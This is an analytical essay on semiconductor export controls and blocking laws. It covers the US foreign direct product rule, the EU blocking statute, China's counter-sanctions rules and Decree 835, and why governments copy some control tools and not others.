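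Selling permission to export is harder to defend. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200 processors to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. The payment does not make the chips less useful to the Chinese military. The administration could say that it no longer considered the chips too dangerous to sell, but then it would not need the payment to justify the sales.

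### Why no court is likely to decide

The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states consent. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, during a case brought by Nicaragua, and China has not given any.

China began a WTO dispute over the American chip controls in December 2022 by requesting consultations, and Washington replied that the WTO was not the place to discuss national security. A ruling against the United States would have little effect, because Washington could appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body. That body has been unable to hear cases since 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of new members. An appeal would therefore keep the ruling from taking effect, as Washington's appeal did in the Hong Kong case.

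A WTO complaint against China could get further. China, the European Union and Japan have agreed to settle appeals by arbitration while the WTO's appeals body is not functioning, and China abolished its rare earth export quotas after losing a WTO case in 2014. But the complainant would have to overcome the security exception, and Announcement No. 61 is suspended.

In American courts, foreign governments cannot sue the United States without its consent, and companies cannot sue over breaches of WTO rules. The 2018 act exempts most export control decisions from the usual judicial review of government agencies. Teter therefore suggests arguing that BIS has plainly exceeded its powers. To win, a company would have to show that BIS had violated a specific, clear and mandatory prohibition. In 2022 a federal appeals court rejected such a claim from the delivery company FedEx, and compared claims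 of this kind to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate last throw in American football. The same court read BIS's powers broadly that year when it refused to suspend the Entity List entry of a Chinese textile company accused of using forced labour.

A company could contest a fine, but large companies have preferred to settle. The question is therefore more likely to come up abroad, in a contract dispute like *Sensor*. A Dutch or South Korean court could order a supplier to deliver despite the American rules. The supplier would then have to choose between disobeying the court and risking its access to American technology.

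## Laws that forbid compliance with foreign controls

A blocking law forbids people under a government's jurisdiction to comply with specified foreign measures. It applies more generally than the Dutch court's 1982 order that Sensor deliver, which helped one customer in one dispute. Britain used a blocking law against the pipeline sanctions, the European Union has had one since 1996, and China has written several since 2021. A company subject to both the foreign measure and the blocking law may have to break one of them, and it usually breaks the one whose violation would harm it less.

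### The European statute

In 1996 the US Congress passed two laws that threatened foreign companies doing business in Cuba, Iran and Libya. The EU responded that November with Regulation 2271/96, known as the blocking statute. It applies only to the foreign laws listed in its annex. The European Commission can add to the list unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

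The statute works as follows:

- A company must tell the Commission within 30 days if a listed law affects its interests.
- It may not comply with the law, either directly or through a subsidiary.
- European courts may not enforce foreign judgments based on the law.
- A company that the law harms can sue whoever caused the damage, and a court can seize the defendant's assets in the EU.
- The Commission can let a company comply if refusing would seriously damage the company's interests or the EU's.

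These duties bind companies incorporated in the EU, including subsidiaries of American ones. Each member state sets its own penalties, and Germany's maximum fine is €500,000.

Governments have rarely enforced the statute. In 2007 Austria opened a case against the bank BAWAG, which had closed about 100 Cubans' accounts while an American fund was buying it. Austria dropped the case after the bank restored the accounts with the US government's permission.

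The largest test of the EU's blocking statute came in 2018, when President Trump left the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored American sanctions. That August, the Commission added the sanctions to the statute's annex, which lists the foreign laws European companies may not obey, but most large European companies left Iran anyway. The French oil company Total had explained in May that American banks took part in more than 90 percent of its financing and that it had over $10 billion invested in the United States, while it had spent less than €40 million on its Iranian gas project. Companies also remembered that the French bank BNP Paribas had paid almost $9 billion in 2014 for violating American sanctions, far more than any European penalty for breaching the statute.

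A company could also hide its reason for leaving. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2021, in a case about Telekom Deutschland, which had ended its contracts with the German branch of Iran's Bank Melli. The court held that a company normally need not explain why it ends a contract. But if the evidence suggests that the company is complying with a listed law, it has to prove otherwise, and a court can annul the termination. The court also required judges to weigh the company's likely losses. This gave the strongest defense to the companies under the most American pressure, such as Telekom, whose parent earned about half its revenue in the United States.

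The statute may have helped more in negotiations. American presidents suspended the right to sue foreign companies over confiscated Cuban property until 2019. However, President Clinton first suspended it several months before the EU adopted the statute, so other European pressure also contributed.

### China's blocking rules and sanctions law

China's first blocking law was MOFCOM's *Rules on Counteracting Unjustified Extra-territorial Application of Foreign Legislation and Other Measures* (2021). According to CTILS's *China Upgrades Countermeasure Toolbox* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, the rules draw on the EU statute. They have the same 30-day reporting duty but do not list the foreign laws they cover. Instead, a group of government departments judges whether each measure complies with international law and how it affects China's interests and companies. MOFCOM can then order people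 not to accept, carry out or observe the measure.

A Chinese company can ask MOFCOM for an exemption from an order, and MOFCOM normally has to decide within 30 days. Chinese victims can sue a person who complies with the foreign measure without an exemption. MOFCOM can also fine Chinese companies that disobey an order, and the rules set no maximum. Unlike the EU statute, the rules explicitly allow the government to support a company that suffers significant losses from obeying an order.

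The rules apply only when a foreign measure restricts business between Chinese parties and a third country. They could therefore cover an American rule that stops a Japanese toolmaker from supplying a Chinese factory, but not one that stops an American toolmaker from doing so.

The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 forbids any organisation or individual from carrying out, or helping to carry out, foreign "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese people or organisations. The government can retaliate with asset freezes, visa bans and bans on business. Victims can sue, and a court can hear the case even if no ministry has identified the foreign measure.

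The Shanghai Maritime Court applied the law to American export controls, according to Morrison Foerster's *China's Court Takes Expansive View in Applying the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law* (2026). A Singaporean carrier had agreed to take surveillance equipment to Panama for a Hong Kong subsidiary of Hikvision, a Chinese manufacturer on the Entity List. Some of the goods were bound for Venezuela and Nicaragua, and the subsidiary refused to say who would use them. The carrier sent the cargo back to Shanghai, citing American export controls and sanctions.

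The court made the defendants pay the full value of the shipment plus interest. It held that compliance with American controls was no defence and that the Chinese law overrode a contract clause choosing Singapore law. China's Supreme People's Court published the decision in June 2026, making it a significant reference for later cases. But the Entity List restricts supplies to Hikvision, not the transport of its products to other buyers, so the carrier may have done more than the list required. A company that refused a sale that American law clearly prohibited would have a more sympathetic case, although the court's reasoning would apply to it too.

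### Decree 835 and the malicious entity list

In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued Decree No. 835. The text in Xinhua's *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) tells the government's legal department, which is the Ministry of Justice, to identify "improper" foreign measures. The ministry considers:

1. whether the measure violates international law and the basic norms of international relations
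2. whether the conduct has an appropriate connection with the foreign country
3. whether the measure endangers China's sovereignty, security or development interests, or harms its citizens and organisations
4. any other factor it thinks relevant

The second criterion is the most useful against the foreign direct product rule, because a Taiwanese chip's only connection with the United States may be a machine in the factory that made it. But the decree also claims Chinese jurisdiction over foreign conduct with an "appropriate nexus" to China. It does not define the term, so China can interpret it narrowly when objecting to US controls and broadly when claiming jurisdiction of its own.

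Once the ministry identifies a measure, nobody may carry it out or help carry it out. Zheng, Ying and colleagues, lawyers at Han Kun, read this as covering people inside and outside China. Exemptions are available only to Chinese citizens and organisations. According to Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026), these organisations include the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies.

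The decree also creates a malicious entity list for foreigners who promote an improper measure or take part in carrying it out. Listed parties can face asset freezes, trade and investment bans, fines and deportation, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The government can extend these penalties to organisations that a listed party controls or helped to set up. Debevoise thinks the word "promote" could cover lobbying. On that reading, an American toolmaker that urged Congress to pass the MATCH Act could be listed even if it never refused a Chinese customer.

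The ministry can also send a prohibition order to a particular company. If the company disobeys, it can lose access to government contracts or foreign trade, and the government can restrict its staff from leaving China.

The ministry first used the decree in May 2026, against the EU's investigation of subsidies to the Chinese security-equipment maker Nuctech. Global Times' *China counters EU extraterritorial overreach in JD.com probe* (2026) reports a second use in August, against a subsidy investigation of the retailer JD.com. Neither case concerned export controls. In both, China objected to European demands for information held in China.

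### Supply chains and due diligence

Under Decree No. 834, issued the same month, the Chinese government can penalise a refusal to sell without finding the foreign rule improper. Article 15 lets it investigate foreign companies that violate "normal market transaction principles" by interrupting business with Chinese customers, or that threaten substantial harm to China's supply chains. Debevoise conclude that the article could cover companies that refuse sales because of foreign export controls. CTILS describe a narrower reading, under which a company could defend itself by showing that its contract allowed the termination and that it gave the customer reasonable time to adjust.

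Article 13 covers collecting supply-chain information in China in ways that violate other Chinese laws. Under American rules, a seller is expected to find out what a chip factory makes, who owns it and where its products go. Asking about this is not automatically illegal in China, but the answers could include data that Chinese law restricts.

On November 30, 2026, three US agencies warned American companies about these decrees and four others. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Warn China Decrees Raise Legal Risks for American Firms* (2026), the agencies said Decree 835 could penalise compliance with American export controls. MOFCOM called the warning a smear on China's laws and said the decrees did not target any particular country.

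### China's first blocking order

MOFCOM first used its 2021 rules on May 2, 2026, in an order concerning American financial sanctions on five Chinese refineries accused of buying Iranian oil. The largest, Hengli's refinery in Dalian, can process 400,000 barrels a day. Hengli denied the accusation (Howe and Chen, 2026).

The sanctions froze the companies' assets and banned transactions with them. MOFCOM forbade anyone to recognise, carry out or comply with these measures. The order binds foreigners in China and the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, according to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026). A bank in Shanghai that cut off Hengli to comply with the sanctions could therefore face a fine and a lawsuit.

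The order changed Chinese policy. *China's unprecedented defiance of U.S. sanctions triggers showdown* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Beijing had quietly allowed its largest companies to comply with American sanctions so they could keep using the American financial system.

However, Chinese regulators may not have wanted the banks to test the order. Days later, Bloomberg reported that the financial regulator had asked the largest banks to pause new loans to the five refineries. The Standard's *China asks banks to pause new loans to US sanctioned refiners* (2026) adds that the guidance was verbal, banks were not to call in existing loans, and Reuters could not verify the report. If the report is accurate, the banks gave Washington part of what it wanted with their own government's approval. The pause may also have been a temporary precaution while officials worked out what the order required.

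Refiners, traders and port officials told S&P Global that they still expected financial pressure from Washington. After visiting Beijing that month, President Trump said he was considering lifting the sanctions, according to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026). The order may have influenced him, but the two governments were also negotiating many other issues.

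### An equipment maker between two laws

Suppose the Singaporean company from the earlier example has a Shanghai subsidiary that services an etching machine at a Chinese factory. The factory bought the machine lawfully, but BIS later put the factory on the Entity List with a footnote 5 designation. The machine breaks down and needs a $2 million module subject to the EAR. BIS refuses a licence to supply it. The subsidiary already has the module in its Shanghai warehouse, but handing it to the factory would be an in-country transfer, which also needs a licence.

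| Choice | Under American rules | Under Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the repair | No violation | The factory can sue, and the government can investigate or blacklist the company |
| Make the repair | A civil fine of up to $4 million, and possibly a denial order or a place on the Entity List | No violation |
| Use only parts, software and technology outside the EAR | No violation if no Americans take part without a required licence | Little risk if the repair works |
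| Ask China for an exemption | No violation if the subsidiary waits | Protection only within the limits of the exemption |
| Let the service contract expire | No violation | A risk if the factory can show that American rules were the reason |

If the broken machine costs the factory $30 million in lost production, a lawsuit in China could cost the company far more than the American fine. The Hikvision award is of little help in estimating the damages, because it covered the value of the goods and not a customer's lost output. But a denial order could stop the company from buying American parts for any of its machines, so it would probably refuse the repair.

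The subsidiary is the easiest target for a lawsuit because its assets are in China. In February and March 2026, the Chinese energy company Haiyue sued the Chinese subsidiaries of two American banks over about $40 million that the banks had blocked under American sanctions. Morrison Foerster reports that courts in Beijing and Shanghai accepted the cases. A foreign parent could also be sued, as the Singaporean carrier was. A contract that sends disputes to arbitration in Singapore might not prevent a lawsuit in China, because a Nanjing court took a sanctions case in 2024 despite such a clause.

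An exemption would not solve the problem. The subsidiary could apply for one only if China had blocked the American rule, and the parent could not apply at all. The 2021 rules also contain no provision that an exemption prevents a lawsuit under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, and that law has no exemption procedure for complying with foreign measures.

The company could try to separate its Chinese business, one of the strategies that Caixin Global's *Inside China's Evolving Anti-Sanctions Playbook* (2026) mentions. Local engineers could make repairs with Chinese parts, without help from American staff. This might work for a pump or a seal, but it is harder for a module containing a chip, because BIS presumes that the chip was made with American tools. Local engineers might also need software from headquarters that is subject to the EAR.

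The reason the company gives for a refusal can also create legal risk. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) warns that a worldwide policy of obeying foreign sanctions could itself count as carrying out or promoting an improper measure. An email that gives the Entity List as the reason would satisfy an American auditor, but it would also help the factory's lawyers in Shanghai make a case against the company.

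### What would make companies obey

The EU and Chinese designs differ most in who decides what to block and whom the ban covers:

| | EU statute | China's 2021 rules | Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law | Decree 835 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who identifies the measure | The Commission, by adding a law to a list | A group of departments led by MOFCOM | A court can decide in a lawsuit | Ministry of Justice |
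| Who must not comply | Mainly EU residents and companies | Mainly people and companies in China | Any organisation or individual | Any organisation or individual |
| Exemption | If refusing to comply would cause serious damage | On application, with no stated criteria | None for complying with foreign measures | "Special circumstances", for Chinese applicants only |
| Main penalty | National fines, often small | Fines with no stated maximum | Asset freezes and bans on business | Blacklisting, trade restrictions and exit restrictions |

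China's laws are more threatening because the government can exclude a company from the Chinese market. It can also act against one company without changing a general list. But China, like Washington, has trouble punishing suppliers it needs. If it expelled ASML or Tokyo Electron for refusing a repair, its chip factories would lose service on many more machines.

Lawsuits are a more credible threat. The customer already knows that the supplier has refused service and has a reason to sue, so the government does not have to find violations. The supplier can also pay damages and stay in China. But if courts often award large sums, suppliers will have reason to keep fewer assets and staff there, and the laws would reduce the service from foreign suppliers that they are meant to protect.

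A blocking law is also more effective if obeying it is commercially possible. In 2019, France, Germany and the United Kingdom set up a company, INSTEX, to handle trade with Iran without dollar payments. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, before its owners dissolved it in 2023. Similarly, a court order cannot supply a Chinese chip factory with the working parts it needs.

A blocking law also does not protect a company in American courts. In a 2001 criminal case over sales to Cuba, the defendants argued that foreign blocking laws had forced them to break the American embargo. The judge rejected this argument because those laws forbade obeying the embargo but did not require anyone to trade with Cuba.

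### European protection against American chip rules

The EU statute does not currently protect chip companies, because its annex covers American laws on Cuba and Iran, not the EAR. European politicians have long wanted broader protection. In a 2019 report for the French prime minister, the member of parliament Raphaël Gauvain called for stronger defences against extraterritorial American laws. The Commission began reviewing the blocking statute in 2021, mainly with sanctions in mind.

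If Congress passes the MATCH Act, the Commission could add it to the blocking law's annex. ASML would then need the Commission's permission to obey the American ban. ASML would have a strong case because of its American suppliers and customers. If the Commission agreed, the blocking law would change little, but if it refused, ASML could lose much more than its Chinese sales.

The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, gives it another option that does not force a company to choose between conflicting laws. It allows tariffs and other trade restrictions against a country that uses economic threats to make the EU or a member state change a policy. The MATCH Act's ultimatum to allied governments appears to fit that description. But a qualified majority of EU governments would first have to agree that the demand was coercion, and they might not want a trade conflict with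 Washington over sales to China.

Neither tool would protect a European company from legal claims in China over European controls. In May 2026 the Chinese chip company Wingtech sued its Dutch subsidiary Nexperia and Nexperia's executives in a Chinese court, seeking about $1.2 billion. Wingtech invoked China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law and blames its losses on Dutch measures, not American ones. ASML could face a similar claim if it refused to service a machine because the Dutch government had denied a licence for the parts.

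## Why governments copy some control tools and not others

China wrote its own version of the foreign direct product rule and drew on the European blocking statute. US allies adopted many of the US controls on machines but not the US claims over foreign-made goods. Political scientists study such patterns as policy diffusion, in which one government's choice of a policy changes the chance that another adopts it. Another possible explanation is that the governments faced similar problems and found similar answers independently.

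### Four ways a policy can spread

Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal symposium on the spread of free markets and democracy, set out four mechanisms and ways to test for them:

| Mechanism | Why a government adopts the policy | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | A stronger government or institution changes the costs and benefits | A powerful actor that wants the policy, a channel for its pressure, and more adoption among countries that depend on it |
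| Competition | The government fears losing exports or investment to countries that have changed their policy | Adoption after direct commercial competitors have adopted |
| Learning | Results abroad change officials' beliefs about what works | Measurable success abroad before adoption |
| Emulation | Officials follow experts, or countries they see as peers, on what is appropriate | Adoption among culturally close countries or through expert networks, even without proof of success |

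One study in the symposium applied these tests to investment treaties. Developing countries were much more likely to sign a treaty when their main competitors for trade and investment had done so, which suggests that the treaties spread through competition.

Simmons and colleagues wanted to explain why governments removed restrictions. A government that deregulates may win business from its neighbours, which gives them a reason to follow. Competition works differently for export controls, because a government that restricts exports loses business and its competitors gain by waiting. Competition should therefore slow the spread of controls and speed up their removal.

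In 1952, for example, the members of CoCom, the West's Cold War export control committee, began to embargo hundreds more items for China than for the Soviet Union. In 1957 Britain dropped the extra restrictions on its own, and other allies followed, as Qiao-Franco and colleagues recount. Lost trade may not have been the only reason, since Western governments were also debating how to exploit divisions between communist countries.

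A small calculation shows how learning works. Suppose that in early 2020 a Chinese official sees a 30 percent chance that foreign companies will generally obey a rule on foreign-made goods. TSMC then stops supplying Huawei. The official thinks this had an 80 percent chance of happening if such rules generally work, and a 20 percent chance if they do not. The official's new estimate is:

(0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.63

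The official has become much more confident, but could still be wrong. TSMC obeyed partly because it could not replace its American machines, so its compliance is weak evidence that companies would obey a rule from a country that supplies nothing as important.

### Telling copying from coincidence

Four signs can help to separate copying from independent choice:

- **Similar text.** Shared details that could easily have been different are better evidence than shared basics. Every export control system needs licences, but an ownership test could use 40 percent as easily as 50.
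- **Timing.** A copy has to come after the original, and a short gap makes a connection more likely. But one event can also prompt two governments to act separately.
- **Drafters' statements.** An official who names a foreign model provides good evidence of copying. Officials may also hide a borrowing, or cite foreign practice only to defend a decision.
- **Prior exposure.** Officials are more likely to understand a tool if it has already affected their own companies. This shows that they could have copied it, not that they did.

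### Allied control lists

The allied lists show all four signs. Some Dutch entries from October 2024 have the same numbers as American ones, and German officials told CSIS that they had added equipment to align with American controls. The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 took effect within about eight months of the two governments' understanding with Washington. Companies in both countries already had to deal with American rules.

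Coercion explains much of this copying. Washington wanted the controls and could press for them, including through the zero de minimis threshold, which BIS waived for allies that had their own control on a lithography machine. Simmons and colleagues also describe a softer form of coercion, in which a large country acts alone and leaves others little choice but to follow. The threshold worked this way because it left the Dutch government only a choice between a Dutch licence and an American one.

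Learning may have contributed too, since American officials reportedly showed Dutch leaders classified intelligence in 2019. Outsiders can't easily separate the effects of learning and pressure, because the same government shared the information and applied the pressure.

South Korea fits this explanation poorly. By March 2025 it had not adopted the controls, although its reliance on the United States for defence and on American equipment for its chip factories made it a likely early adopter. It held back partly because it feared Chinese retaliation. A theory of coercion therefore has to include pressure against a policy as well as pressure for it.

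### China's direct-product and ownership rules

The resemblance between Article 49 of China's 2024 regulation and the American de minimis and direct product rules could be a coincidence, because a government has few grounds for controlling foreign-made goods other than that they contain its country's products or were made with its country's technology.

The details are harder to explain this way. MOFCOM used a 50 percent ownership test in its rare earth announcement ten days after BIS published the Affiliates Rule. Qiao-Franco and colleagues see "clear inspiration" from the American system in China's blacklist and in its claims of authority over transfers abroad. They also note that China's 2024 control list uses five-character codes similar to American and European ones.

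Ten days is a short time to write the whole announcement. MOFCOM may have had most of it ready and added the ownership clause late, so the timing is better evidence that it copied the clause from the Affiliates Rule than that the rule caused the announcement. MOFCOM had also proposed controlling foreign products with Chinese content in a June 2017 draft of the Export Control Law, almost three years before the Huawei version of the American rule. The legislature left that idea out of the final law, and the State Council brought it back in 2024.

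MOFCOM defended the announcement by calling such controls common international practice, which is not quite an admission that it copied the United States. The political scientist Henry Farrell writes that China is "very deliberately copying the US". He infers this from the resemblance and the order of events, not from a drafter's account. But independent invention is very unlikely, because China's largest technology company had lost its main chip supplier to the American rule and Chinese officials must have known the rule well.

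None of the four mechanisms fully describes this kind of copying. Washington did not coerce China into adopting a direct product rule, because it did not want China to have one. Learning comes closest, because Chinese officials had seen the rule work against Huawei. But believing that the rule works does not explain why China would use it against the country that invented it. Explaining that requires a motive such as retaliation or deterrence.

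### China's blocking rules

China's 2021 blocking rules resemble the EU's blocking statute, although the EU was not China's main opponent. CTILS, the Chinese legal analysis, traces the rules to that statute, and shared details such as the 30-day reporting deadline support this. The timing is weaker evidence because the EU statute was already more than 24 years old. China had little direct experience of the statute, but it had plenty of experience with the American measures that such a law is meant to resist.

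Most large European companies had left Iran after 2018 despite the EU blocking statute, so China cannot have copied the statute for its success. China may have learned from the failure, since it added government support for companies that lost money by obeying the Chinese rules. It could also have borrowed the European design because it looked respectable, as a blocking law is easier to defend abroad if the European Union already has one.

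### Three explanations of China's borrowing

Rao (2025) argues in *China's Turn to National Security Lawfare* that rivalry spreads national-security law between opponents. Beyond export controls, China's foreign investment reviews resemble those of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, its cybersecurity reviews resemble American reviews of foreign communications technology, and its sanctions lists resemble American ones. In each of these areas, American measures had already hit Chinese companies.

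China could already retaliate without these laws. After South Korea agreed to host an American missile-defence system, China closed supermarkets owned by the South Korean company Lotte without any comparable legal framework. Rao (2025), in *Signaling Through National Security Lawmaking*, draws on interviews to argue that China writes laws to show its resolve. A law is more credible than a diplomatic protest because it takes staff and money to administer, and because the public may expect the government to carry out threats it has put in writing. It also disrupts trade and frightens investors less than immediate retaliation does.

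Rao expects that if the laws fail to deter, China will use them more to keep its threats credible. The rare earth announcement of October 2025 and the first blocking order in May 2026 fit this expectation.

However, a signal works only if others can see it. South Korean newspapers reported that China privately warned South Korean manufacturers in 2025 not to supply the American military. If the reports are right, China was using its rules to control particular sales rather than to impress a wide audience. China's blocking rules also weaken the argument that it copies American tools. Rivalry with the United States explains why China wanted such rules, but their design came largely from Europe.

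Another explanation is that the ZTE and Huawei cases convinced China that American law could destroy its leading companies. In 2017 the Chinese telecoms manufacturer ZTE agreed to pay more than $1 billion over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. The next year, Washington cut ZTE off from American parts for breaking the settlement, and the company had to stop its main operations. Canada arrested Huawei's chief financial officer that December. On this account, China then built matching legal weapons but held back the strongest until it had enough industrial power to use them.

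The dates fit fairly well. China created its main legal tools between 2019 and 2021 but put no company on the Unreliable Entity List until 2023. The first two were Lockheed Martin and a Raytheon business, American arms makers that had little to lose in China. China first used the blacklist in its Export Control Law in January 2025 and had put more than 80 organisations on it by that November, according to Qiao-Franco and colleagues.

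The 2017 draft of the Export Control Law came before ZTE's shutdown and the Huawei arrest, so those shocks cannot have started the process. The claim that China waited deliberately is also hard to test, because almost any delay can look deliberate. A simpler explanation for part of the delay is that MOFCOM had no detailed rule on foreign-made goods until Article 49 took effect in December 2024.

Qiao-Franco and colleagues go back further, to the 1990s, when foreign governments were pressing China over sales connected with weapons of mass destruction and Chinese trade was growing too fast for the old system of state monopolies. China responded with licensing rules for nuclear, chemical and military goods. In 2002 it issued missile export rules that followed the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of supplier states that it had not joined. China therefore had the basic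 parts of its present system, such as control lists, licences and promises about end use, long before the dispute over Huawei.

China was already copying international rules in the 1990s, so this history does not show that it developed its controls independently. The history also does not explain the 50 percent clause or the ban on supplies to foreign militaries, and Qiao-Franco and colleagues do not claim that it does. They call the rapid growth of the past decade "almost entirely a symptom" of tensions, mainly with the United States.

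They disagree with Rao more about when the story starts than about what happened. In their account, China also had its own economic reasons to restrict exports of raw materials. If it does, foreign customers may instead buy Chinese batteries and cars, which earn more than the materials. China would have had this reason even without an American example.

China Kennisnetwerk (2026), a research network that the Dutch foreign ministry funds, also describes a long-term Chinese strategy called the "foreign-related rule of law", which extends domestic law to dealings abroad. This strategy makes it more likely that China would have written some laws of this kind anyway. But one of its purposes is to counter foreign sanctions and export controls, so it is not independent of American policy.

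### Who can use a chokepoint

A government can easily copy the text of the foreign direct product rule, but the copy has little effect if foreign companies can ignore it. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains which states have the power to make them comply. It describes the world economy as a set of networks, made of nodes, such as banks, and the connections between them. New members tend to connect to the nodes that already have the most connections, so a few become hubs that others cannot easily avoid.

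A state with jurisdiction over a hub can collect information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also deny others access to the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect, but it needs suitable laws and institutions to do either.

Their two main examples show why a government needs both jurisdiction and the right domestic institutions. By 2016, about 11,000 financial institutions in more than 200 countries sent payment instructions through SWIFT, a messaging cooperative based near Brussels. The United States lacked sole jurisdiction over SWIFT, so it could cut a country off only with European agreement. On the internet, it had jurisdiction over the main companies and could obtain their data, but it lacked the domestic institutions to shut other countries out.

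Fishman writes in *Foreign Affairs* that a chokepoint requires a near monopoly, not just market leadership. Nvidia has more than 85 percent of the market for AI chips, and China's share of rare earth refining is similarly high. By contrast, if Canada claimed control over every foreign product made with Canadian software, a Malaysian manufacturer could switch to another supplier, and the rule would mainly hurt Canadian software companies.

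Licensing can also produce the panopticon effect. Farrell notes that China has demanded extensive company information from applicants for rare earth licences, and that businesses and governments have objected. In 2021, the United States similarly asked chipmakers for data on their inventories and customers, and warned that it could compel them to answer. A licence requirement can therefore give a government valuable information even if it approves most sales.

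Farrell and Newman predicted in 2019 that states under pressure would try to leave these networks or "turn network effects back on their more powerful adversaries". China has done both, by building its own chip industry and controlling rare earths. Europe tried to leave by trading with Iran without dollar payments, but this failed because companies still needed the dollar for their other business.

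The Netherlands is the hardest case for the chokepoint theory to explain. ASML has a monopoly on extreme ultraviolet lithography, so the Dutch government could in principle claim control over every chip that foreign factories make with ASML's machines. TSMC would struggle to ignore such a rule. A chokepoint therefore makes a direct product rule possible, but a government needs some other reason to want one.

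### Why Europe, Japan and South Korea have not followed

Ignorance cannot be the reason, since European companies have dealt with American direct product rules for decades.

Legal tradition partly explains Europe's choices. Bromley, Brockmann and Maletta's *Developments in the European Union’s dual-use and arms trade controls* explains that the EU's common rules on dual-use goods cover exports, brokering, transit and trans-shipment. Learn Export Compliance's *A Comparison Between U.S. Export Controls and European Export Controls* notes that the rules rarely apply to reexports. They can still affect trade between two foreign countries. For example, a sale from India to Pakistan arranged by someone in Germany may need a European licence if the goods could serve a weapons programme or certain military uses. The rule applies because the broker is in the EU, not because of how the goods were made.

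European governments also rejected control based on the origin of goods in the 1982 pipeline dispute. If they adopted it now, they would weaken their case against the MATCH Act. This objection has limits, because the EU does regulate foreign companies in other fields, such as through its data protection law, which applies to businesses abroad that offer services to people in the EU. But a company can avoid that law by staying out of the European market, while a chip factory cannot avoid the American rule just by refusing American customers. *Extraterritoriality*, by the French think tank Institut Montaigne, describes a "nascent" European debate on such measures.

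The EU's institutions are another obstacle. *The power of control*, a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, calls the EU's export control framework "much more confined and less coherent" than the American one and says the EU has no firm policy on China to guide its controls. The EU needed five years of difficult negotiations to agree on its 2021 dual-use regulation. A direct product rule would raise new questions, such as which of the 27 member states should license a sale by a Taiwanese company with no European office.

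These explanations fit Japan poorly. Its single national government and flexible export control law seem to give it the necessary institutions. It also seems to have a chokepoint, because Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive material for extreme ultraviolet lithography.

Japan and the Netherlands may have less use for the rule. The items they most want to keep out of China are machines shipped from their own ports, where customs officers can stop them. The United States wants to stop AI processors that ship from Taiwan, and China wants to influence goods that foreign factories make from its rare earths. Both governments need a rule that covers products made abroad with their inputs. This does not fully explain Japan's choice, because Japan also supplies important chemicals to foreign chip factories.

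American law covers much of the remaining gap. A Japanese direct product rule for advanced chips would mostly apply to chips from factories that also use American machines, and BIS already controls those chips. Japan would gain little, its companies' customers would need another licence, and China might retaliate. An ally might change its mind if it thought Washington too lenient. If it objected to sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, for example, it could use its own direct product rule to block them. None has adopted one, which suggests that the allies do not want tighter chip controls enough to challenge Washington over them.

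South Korea has a weaker chokepoint because, although it leads in high-bandwidth memory, the American company Micron makes it too. South Korea also has another reason for caution, since claiming control over foreign processors that contain its memory would restrict Nvidia, one of its chipmakers' most important customers. Until 2024, South Korean law also tied export controls to established multilateral agreements.

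Taiwan could become the exception because it plans to align its regulations with the American rule. It can already stop chips at its own ports and has no obvious need to claim control over foreign factories. If it adopted a full direct product rule, American pressure would explain the decision better than any gap in its own controls.
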